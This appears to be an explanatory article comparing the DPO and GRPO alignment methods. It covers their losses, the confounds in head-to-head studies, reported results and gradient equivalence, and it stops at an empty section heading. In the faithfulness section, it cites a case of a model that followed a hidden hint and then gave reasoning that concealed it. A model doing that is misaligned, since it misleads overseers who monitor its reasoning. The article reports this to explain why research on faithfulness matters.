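# Why comparisons of DPO and GRPO for aligning language models conflict, and what a fair one would need

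## What are DPO and GRPO, and what changes when one is swapped for the other?

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers usually comes next, and a further stage trains the model toward responses that people prefer or that pass some check. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two widely used methods for that last stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath*, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2024, introduced GRPO as a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO trains a second large network alongside the language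 model to predict rewards, and GRPO needs less computation because it omits that network.

### The shared aim

Both methods go back to one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, and $y$ is a response to it. The model being trained is $\pi$ (the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that is higher for better responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ itself produces.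 It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized.

The penalty is there because rewards are imperfect. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and that without some restraint the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The reward can come from a reward model, which is trained to score responses as human raters would. It learns from comparisons between responses, usually on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response whose reward is higher by 1 then has a 73% chance of being preferred. If a task has a known answer, a program can check the response instead,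 which gives a verifiable reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds. For math problems, a program marked each answer right or wrong, counting 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. For open-ended requests taken from real ChatGPT conversations, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored each response.

### The DPO loss

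For any given reward the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response has a reward one unit above another's, the best policy multiplies its odds over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

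$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It needs no separate reward model, and the loss does not require the model to generate text during training.

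$\beta$ converts changes in log-probability into units of reward. When it is large, a small move away from the reference model is enough to account for a preference, so the loss flattens early and the model stays close to the reference model. The smaller $\beta$ is, the farther the model has to move to reach the same loss. Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the best value depends on both the model and the data. He also points out that because the loss contains only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster.

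### The GRPO update

GRPO keeps the reward explicit and generates its own data. For one prompt, a training step goes as follows.

1. The current model, stored for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$. Each response sampled during training is a rollout.
2. A reward model or a checker scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$. This number is the advantage, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in response $i$ receives the same one.
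4. For every token $t$ of every response $i$, the trainer calculates

$$\min\left( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \right) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The trainer adds up these values within each response, divides the sum by the response's length in tokens, and averages the results over the group. The update changes the model so as to increase that average.

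Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. Once a token in an above-average response has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was at sampling time, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. The same is true of lowering the probability of a token in a below-average response once the ratio has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, $\rho$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, sampled 64 responses per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

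Later users have changed the formula considerably. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents an open-source implementation in which $\beta$ is zero by default, so there is no KL penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. They also did not divide by response length, a step that earlier work had found to bias training. Two studies that report a result for "GRPO" may therefore have trained with different objectives.

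### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model samples four answers, of which two are correct.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Role in DPO | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 102 | 1 | preferred | +1 |
| B: 102 | 1 | unused | +1 |
| C: 112 | 0 | rejected | −1 |
| D: 96 | 0 | unused | −1 |

For DPO, the trainer picks one correct and one incorrect answer at random, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. Here it picks A as the correct answer and C as the incorrect one, out of four possible pairs. At the first update the model is still identical to its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The update makes A more likely and C less likely, and does not use B or D.

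For GRPO, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the advantages in the table. The standard deviation can also be calculated by dividing by one less than the number of answers, as a Hugging Face course does to get 0.53 for eight answers with four correct. Under that convention, the four advantages above shrink to ±0.87.

If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, neither method would have learned anything from the reward, because DPO could not form a pair and every GRPO advantage would be zero. If only one of the four had been right, the DPO pair would look the same as it does now, but GRPO would give the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When a reward model scores the responses, DPO commonly takes the best and worst and keeps only their order, while GRPO also uses the size of the differences.

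### Offline, semi-online and online training

In that example both methods trained on responses that the same model had just produced, which is not the case in most published comparisons. Training is offline when all the responses exist before the first update, online when the model generates new ones at every update, and semi-online when it does so every few updates. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with the synchronization interval $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline training is $s = \infty$, online training is $s = 1$, and their semi-online runs used 5, 10 or 100.

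The DPO loss works at any value of $s$, since it does not depend on how the responses were produced. GRPO's update assumes that they come from the current model or one only slightly older, so its users normally run it online. DPO is associated with old data largely by custom. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for instance, reports tuning both offline and online DPO.

Whether responses are out of date is also a separate question from whether the model wrote them. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model in training. Offline responses sampled from the starting model are on-policy at the first update and become outdated as the model changes. Other offline responses never came from the model at all. Rafailov and colleagues described a pipeline that samples from the reference model and collects human labels, but they expected that people would in practice want to reuse public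 preference datasets. In a recent example from Lambert, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

### What changes at once

When a study sets standard offline DPO against standard GRPO, all of the following typically differ between the two runs.

| | Standard offline DPO | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|
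| Who wrote the responses | Often other models or people, sometimes the starting model | The model in training |
| How fresh they are | Fixed before the first update | New at every update, or nearly so |
| Reward signal | Preference labels, given once | A checker or reward model that scores each new response |
| Responses used per prompt | Two | A group, often between 4 and 64 |
| Loss | Logistic loss on the pair | Clipped update, weighted by advantage |
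| Regularization | Implicit, through the reference model inside the loss | A separate KL penalty, often switched off |
| Compute | Training on stored text | Training, plus generation and scoring throughout |

The difference in compute can be very large. The 2026 study *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that a version of GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face, generation is often the main bottleneck in online training, and online DPO requires it too.

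The reward row doesn't show that the reward model's role also changes. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, compared offline with online DPO. In offline DPO, the reward model labeled the data once. In online DPO, it kept scoring the language model's new outputs during training, which *CroCo* argues amplified the reward model's biases. The comparison did not include GRPO, so this kind of weakness comes from online training with a learned reward rather than from a particular loss.

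Regularization is hard to match because $\beta$ plays a different role in each formula, so using the same value in both does not mean the two models are equally constrained. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit in the use of the reference model. Setting $\beta$ to zero in the DPO loss above fixes the loss at $\log 2$ whatever the model does, so nothing trains, whereas in GRPO it only removes the KL penalty and training continues.

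*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with online GRPO, so several of these differences vary at once. It tested both methods at the same four values of $\beta$, from 0 to 1, and measured how often the model's output kept to a required format on unfamiliar test prompts. GRPO succeeded every time, even at $\beta = 0$, while DPO failed badly at low values. The paper's explanation is that the GRPO model generated its own training data and received a reward of −1 for each malformed output, whereas offline DPO used only the two responses in each stored pair. This is plausible, but it attributes the gap to data and rewards. Online DPO with malformed outputs ranked last might also have kept to the format, but the sweep did not include it.

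A confound is a difference between two runs, other than the one under study, that could explain the gap in their results. Data source and reward signal are confounds here if the claim is about the loss, but not for every question. A developer with a fixed budget and a stock of preference pairs may want to know which whole recipe gives the better model. That comparison should include both the fresh data GRPO uses and the cost of generating them. A researcher who wants to know which loss makes better use of the same information has to keep everything else in the table the same, as far as the two formulas allow. Both questions are legitimate, but it is a mistake to compare whole recipes and report the winner as the better loss.

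*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already split training methods into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the two into an update. Its entries for DPO and GRPO differ in all three. DPO learned from the starting model's samples with a correctness check, and GRPO learned from the current model's samples with a reward model, the reverse of today's usual pairing of DPO with preferences and GRPO with checkable answers. Lanchantin and colleagues treated the training regime and the algorithm as separate axes and ran DPO at several values of $s$. Their comparison of offline DPO with GRPO tests whole recipes, while their comparison of online DPO with GRPO comes much closer to testing only the losses. Even so, the math runs in the online comparison used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and only the DPO run refreshed its reference model during training.

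## What have head-to-head studies reported, and where do they disagree?

Three small studies published between December 2025 and June 2026 trained the same language models with DPO and with GRPO and came to different conclusions. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) favored GRPO for larger models. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) judged GRPO unstable and used DPO to build its final model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured nearly identical chat quality after training with either method.

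All three studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They also ran DPO offline, on stored pairs of responses.

### Accuracy on math problems

Mohammadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. For DPO they used 1,200 triplets, each with a question, a preferred solution and a rejected one. For GRPO they used a similar number of problems, about 15% of the GSM8K training set, and had the model write four responses to each. Two of the four parts of the GRPO reward were for keeping to a required format, one was for the correct final answer, and one was for consistent numerical reasoning.

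The learning rate and LoRA settings were the same for both methods at every size, but the length of training differed. DPO ran for three epochs (passes through the data) and GRPO ran for one. After the DPO runs, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss. A short warm-up on about 80 examples taught the response format. The paper describes this warm-up alongside GRPO and does not specify whether the DPO models had it too.

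The test consisted of 200 GSM8K questions kept out of training. The models answered with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token.

| Model size | DPO accuracy | GRPO accuracy | Lead, in questions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5% | 25.0% | DPO by 13 |
| 3B | 16.5% | 5.5% | DPO by 22 |
| 7B | 43.5% | 72.0% | GRPO by 57 |
| 14B | 74.0% | 75.5% | GRPO by 3 |

DPO was ahead on the two smaller models and GRPO on the two larger ones. At 14B, GRPO led by only three questions, and the two methods tied at 88.5% when scored by majority vote over several answers to each question. GRPO's only large lead in accuracy was therefore at 7B.

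Oddly, both methods did much worse at 3B than at 1.5B. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that did not suit the 3B model, since accuracy recovered at 7B. But if shared settings could hurt both methods at 3B, they could also have hurt DPO at 7B, where it scored 30 points lower than at 14B. The paper doesn't report the models' scores before this training, so readers can't tell from the table whether either method improved them.

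Zeng and Huang also used GSM8K, but they wanted to build a small model specialized in statistics. They fine-tuned several versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on different mixtures of math, statistics and general data, then trained some of these versions further with GRPO or DPO. They tested the models on 1,319 GSM8K problems, 287 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for AP Statistics (an introductory college-level course), and 2,357 easy science questions from the ARC benchmark.

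The study tested three GRPO configurations, which differed in LoRA rank (a higher rank means more trainable parameters) and in how many GSM8K problems were mixed with the statistics data. The rank-32 run used 4,000 GSM8K problems, and the other two used 1,000.

| Fine-tuned version | Further training | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | 57.92% | 37.98% | 41.89% |
| v1 | GRPO, rank 8 | 58.45% | 38.33% | 42.32% |
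| v2 | None | 58.53% | 39.72% | 40.36% |
| v2 | GRPO, rank 32 | 55.42% | 40.07% | 39.85% |
| v2 | GRPO, rank 8 | 53.98% | 40.42% | 39.85% |
| v2 | GRPO, rank 16 | 57.16% | 40.07% | 35.32% |
| v2 | DPO | 57.85% | 40.07% | 40.27% |
| v3.3 | None | 53.60% | 41.46% | 36.77% |
| v3.3 | DPO | 57.24% | 41.46% | 41.13% |
| v3.4 | None | 54.59% | 41.11% | 40.61% |
| v3.4 | DPO | 58.98% | 41.46% | 41.81% |

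Only v2 was trained with both DPO and GRPO. Every GRPO run lowered its GSM8K score, by 1.4 to 4.6 points, and the rank-16 run also lost 5 points on ARC. DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 0.7 points and barely changed the other two scores. On AP Statistics, the test closest to the project's purpose, all four runs gained one or two correct answers out of 287 questions. So DPO did better than GRPO on v2 because it lowered scores less, but it hardly improved the model.

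The better evidence for DPO seems to come from v3.3 and v3.4, where it raised GSM8K scores by about 4 points and raised ARC scores too. These two versions had lost much of their general ability during fine-tuning, and DPO restored some of it. Zeng and Huang did not try GRPO on either version, so their results don't show whether GRPO could do the same.

The training data also differed. DPO used 2,382 statistics pairs written by Google's Gemini and 2,393 math pairs. GRPO used a separate Gemini-written set of 2,255 statistics examples and the GSM8K problems. The fine-tuning data for v2 had already included both of GRPO's sources, so the model had just learned from worked answers to the same questions. The data listed for v1 included neither source, and GRPO raised all three of v1's scores, but only by 7 questions on GSM8K, 1 on AP Statistics and 10 on ARC. The overlap may have contributed to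 GRPO's poor results on v2, but one run on v1 is not enough to establish that. The main text also does not state what reward GRPO used.

DPO was not always stable in this project either. Zeng and Huang built two other models from the version of Llama-3.2-3B that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. After DPO, the GSM8K score of one fell from 33.89% to 27.90%, and that of the other from 36.47% to 26.99%. Both drops are larger than any that GRPO caused on v2. Zeng and Huang attribute them to the models not following instructions well enough, or not having absorbed enough knowledge, to learn from preferences. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that DPO is stable only when the starting model is suitable.

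### Quality of the written reasoning

Mohammadi and colleagues mainly wanted to know which method gives more faithful chain-of-thought reasoning, not which is more accurate. Reasoning is faithful when the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can be misled if its real reasons are different. The paper cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an incorrect hint hidden in the prompt, then gave a persuasive explanation that didn't mention the hint.

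The study scored the model's reasoning on two measures, each from 0 to 1. The first used a natural language inference (NLI) model to test whether the reference explanation logically followed from the reasoning. For the second, a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated how coherent and correct the reasoning was.

| Model size | Measure | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | NLI | 0.313 | 0.476 |
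| 1.5B | Gemma rating | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| 14B | NLI | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| 14B | Gemma rating | 0.576 | 0.748 |

At 14B, GRPO scored 56% higher than DPO on the NLI measure and 30% higher on the Gemma rating, although the two models were about equally accurate. GRPO also led on both measures at 7B. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage appears only in larger models, but on the NLI measure it led by almost as much at 1.5B as at 14B.

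These measures also seem unlikely to capture faithfulness, because a model could reach an answer by a shortcut, write out a textbook solution, and still score well on both. To detect this, a test would have to change something that affects the answer, such as a hidden hint, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The scores are better evidence that GRPO produced clearer and more complete solutions. GRPO's reward may partly explain this, because it favored orderly formatting and consistent numbers, which DPO could learn only to the extent that its stored pairs showed them.

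### Chat quality and internal changes

Sinha and colleagues compared six training methods, including DPO and GRPO, on three instruction-tuned models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated responses. They measured chat quality with MT-Bench, a set of conversations in eight categories from math to roleplay, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses out of 10.

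They also trained a linear probe on each model's internal activations. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts which of two responses is labeled as preferred in the UltraFeedback dataset. Those labels come from ratings by an AI model, not by people. A more accurate probe means the preference is easier to read from the activations. The table gives each probe's accuracy at the layer where it was most accurate.

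| Model | MT-Bench: before | DPO | GRPO | Probe: before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 76.6% | 76.7% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 84.4% | 80.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.35 | 89.0% | 84.7% | 94.8% |

DPO had the higher MT-Bench average on all three models, but by no more than 0.09 points. In the 24 category comparisons (eight categories on three models), DPO scored higher in 14 and GRPO in 7, with 3 ties. The largest category gap, 0.75 points for writing on SmolLM3-3B, favored GRPO. In math, GRPO led on SmolLM3-3B and DPO led on the other two models.

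The two methods seem to have nearly tied because neither had much effect. Neither changed any model's average by more than 0.15 points, and both lowered it on SmolLM3-3B. The test can detect large changes, since another of the six methods, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), reduced the Llama model's average from 6.33 to 2.12.

The probes show a much bigger difference. GRPO made preferences easier to read from the activations of all three models, while DPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen. Sinha and colleagues also matched internal features before and after training, and concluded that DPO had rotated features the models already used to represent preferences. They acknowledge that they did not test whether these changes caused any behavior. A model whose activations separate good from bad responses more clearly does not necessarily write better ones, and the MT-Bench scores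 do not indicate that GRPO's models did.

This study used different versions of UltraFeedback for DPO and GRPO. According to the paper, the probe data came from the "corresponding" version, so the probes for the two methods may have used different pairs. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and its probe results stayed almost exactly at the starting level.

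The training settings also differed, with GRPO using twice DPO's learning rate and no KL penalty. The listed GRPO settings include a length penalty and weights for chosen and rejected responses, but the paper names no reward model and does not explain how these settings combined into a reward.

### Safety and refusals

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in the abstract of *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* to compare GRPO with PPO and DPO on safety, but their experiments include no DPO or PPO runs. They explain that a full comparison was beyond their resources, and they speculate about how the other methods would have done. A reader who relies on abstracts could easily count the paper as evidence that GRPO beats DPO.

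The study does show that GRPO improved on the starting models. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on prompts designed to provoke harmful or otherwise undesirable responses, using a reward model that graded politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. The average safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 at 0.5B, from 0.62 to 0.82 at 7B and from 0.67 to 0.85 at 14B. These scores may overstate the improvement, because the same reward model was used for training and testing. A small human check gives the gains some support. On 100 prompts, three annotators preferred the trained 7B model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

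When the team replaced the four separate grades with a single combined score on the 0.5B model, safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the model refused somewhat more often than it needed to. Both runs used GRPO, so changing the reward alone altered how the model traded safety against usefulness, which matters for any future comparison with DPO.

A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on a test that counts only harmful responses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model responds harmfully to three sets of dangerous requests and how often it refuses the harmless prompts in a test called XSTest. Li and colleagues had no separate test for unnecessary refusals. They inferred from the actionability score that their models were not refusing too much.

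### The verdicts side by side

The studies' results conflict somewhat less than their conclusions do. In all three studies, DPO was ahead of GRPO or roughly level with it on most tests of the answers from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. GRPO's one large win in accuracy came at 7B, but only Mohammadi and colleagues compared the methods on models that large, so we can't separate the effect of size from the other choices in that study. On the NLI measure of written reasoning, GRPO was already well ahead at 1.5B. In two larger projects, Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference between GRPO and DPO once DPO also trained online, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that the ranking of methods changed with model size.

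The table also includes the audio equalization study described earlier.

| Study | Task | Winner | Size of gap | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 1.5B and 3B | Math accuracy | DPO | 6.5 and 11 points | Stored pairs against new responses; three epochs against one; GRPO's reward for format and numbers |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 7B and 14B | Math accuracy | GRPO | 28.5 and 1.5 points | As above |
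| Mohammadi and colleagues, 14B | Quality of written reasoning | GRPO | 0.18 (NLI) and 0.17 (Gemma rating), out of 1 | As above |
| Zeng and Huang, version v2 | Math accuracy | DPO | 0.7 to 3.9 points | Different training sets; GRPO's had already served for fine-tuning |
| Zeng and Huang, version v2 | Statistics questions | None | At most 1 question out of 287 | As above |
| Zeng and Huang, version v2 | Science questions | DPO | 0.4 to 5 points | As above |
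| Sinha and colleagues | Chat quality | Nearly level, DPO slightly ahead | 0.01 to 0.09 points out of 10 | Different versions of the dataset; learning rate; KL penalty; stored pairs against new responses |
| Sinha and colleagues | Reading preferences from activations | GRPO | 5 to 14 points of probe accuracy | As above, and possibly different probe data |
| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* | Keeping to an output format | GRPO | Large at low values of β | Stored pairs against new responses; GRPO's explicit penalty for malformed output |

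## How similar are the two losses when the data are the same?

When DPO and GRPO train on the same sampled answers and a checker marks each one right or wrong, their first updates point in the same direction on average. Both make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. They differ in how much weight they give to each prompt and each pair of answers, and this difference grows during training.

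### The two gradients

Suppose the model samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt $x$, with $m$ of them correct (reward 1) and $n$ wrong (reward 0). For an answer $y$, let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ be its score function, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average score functions of the correct and wrong answers. The GRPO update then follows in three steps.

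1. The mean reward is $m/G$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/G$.
2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong answer an advantage of $-\sqrt{m/n}$.
3. Multiplying each score function by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\left( m\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{m}}\;\bar{s}_+ - n\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{n}}\;\bar{s}_- \right) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right)$$

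This result assumes one update per batch (so clipping has no effect), no KL penalty and no division by response length. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the group-standard-deviation identity, because the weight $\sqrt{mn}/G$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Differentiating the DPO loss gives an update for one pair:

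$$g_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left( s(y_w) - s(y_l) \right)$$

The margin $\Delta$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. It is zero at the first update and grows as the model comes to favor the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does.

The difference between two averages equals the average difference over all $mn$ pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so GRPO in effect averages over every such pair. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also shows this. At the first update, every DPO pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. If the trainer picks one correct and one wrong answer at random, the expected DPO update is $\frac{\beta}{2}(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, which has the same direction as GRPO's update.

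For a group of eight answers and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO advantage, correct / wrong | GRPO weight | DPO weight at the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | No pair |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 | No pair |

Developers set a separate learning rate for each method, so the overall size of the weights matters little compared with how they vary between prompts. GRPO gives a prompt with half its answers correct about 1.5 times the weight of a prompt with one correct answer, while DPO gives both the same weight.

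### Two rollouts instead of sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* that sampling a group of answers matters mainly because it supplies right and wrong answers to the same prompt. The usual explanation for sampling a large group is that it gives a more accurate average reward to compare each answer with. Because the same model wrote the right and wrong answers, their gradients should share some of their random variation, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of it. If the correlation between the two gradients is $\rho$, the best possible subtraction removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance, so a correlation of 0.9 would remove 81% of it. GRPO gives the two averages equal weight when it subtracts them, which is not always best. When both gradients have the same variance, equal weighting reduces the variance only if the correlation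 is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues argue that the correlation is substantial but report no measurement of it.

If contrast is what matters, two rollouts per prompt should be enough. When one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. Wu and colleagues trained three models with two rollouts per prompt and compared them with the same models trained with sixteen. They used two training sets: MATH, which is a collection of competition problems, and 7,500 problems sampled from another math collection, DAPO-Math-17k. Each score in the table averages results on five math tests, with 32 answers sampled per question.

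| Model and training set | Before | 2 rollouts | 16 rollouts | Hours, 2 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math sample | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math sample | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

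Groups of two rollouts did slightly worse than groups of sixteen in four of the five settings, but each run needed 150,000 rollouts instead of 1.2 million and took, on average, 21% of the training time. Wu and colleagues report that the two-rollout models kept 98.1% of the sixteen-rollout models' performance, but that figure includes the accuracy the models had before training. Averaged over the table, accuracy rose by 15.9 points with two rollouts and by 17.0 points with sixteen, so the smaller groups still achieved about 94% of the improvement with an eighth of the rollouts.

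The runs differed in more than group size. To keep 512 rollouts in every batch, the researchers used 256 prompts per batch instead of 32 in the two-rollout runs, and raised the learning rate eightfold to match. All three models also belong to the Qwen family or derive from it. Most importantly for the comparison with DPO, the researchers did not train any model with the DPO loss. The study shows that GRPO can often learn from one contrast per prompt, which makes the similarity between the two losses more convincing, but the DPO loss might have done better or worse on the same pairs.

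### When two rollouts should fail

A prompt gives no signal when the model's $G$ answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves the prompt with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate on the prompt | No signal, 2 rollouts | No signal, 8 rollouts | No signal, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 68% | 17% | 3% |
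| 5% or 95% | 90.5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

Very hard and very easy prompts are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, each attempted 64 times. At those rates, 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen would give no signal. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, so larger groups would hardly help on those. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the waste with two questions. The model solves the easier one on its second attempt, so a group of eight is larger than necessary. It first solves the harder one on its tenth attempt, so a group of eight gives no signal.

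Wu and colleagues reply that small groups need not hurt on hard prompts if the total number of rollouts stays the same. Eight visits to a prompt with two rollouts each give at least as good a chance of a correct answer as one visit with sixteen, provided the model doesn't get worse in between. The argument is sound, but their main experiment did not keep the total the same. Over ten passes through the data, the two-rollout models made 20 attempts at each prompt and the sixteen-rollout models made 160. If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time and doesn't improve during training, its chance of at least one success is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160.

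The test results give only weak evidence of such harm. With two rollouts instead of sixteen, the DeepSeek model was 9.6 percentage points less likely to get at least one of 32 answers to an AIME 2025 competition problem right, but the 7B Qwen model trained on MATH was 4.6 points more likely. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the groups that gave no signal with new samples. In a longer run on MATH, two rollouts with replacement did better than sixteen rollouts and took less time.

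Small groups can also make training noisier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested groups of two, four and eight on a 1.5B model, and the training objective fluctuated most with groups of two. Wu and colleagues' larger prompt batches should counteract this, because the noise averages out over more prompts.

Group size also changes how much each prompt counts. Averaged over many samples, a prompt solved with probability $p$ has weight $p(1-p)$ with two rollouts, and its weight approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in very large groups. A prompt solved half the time gets 5.3 times the weight of one solved 5% of the time under two-rollout GRPO, but only 2.3 times with very large groups. Smaller groups therefore shift training toward prompts of medium difficulty, although Wu and colleagues describe group size as mainly affecting the variance of the estimate.

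### After the first update

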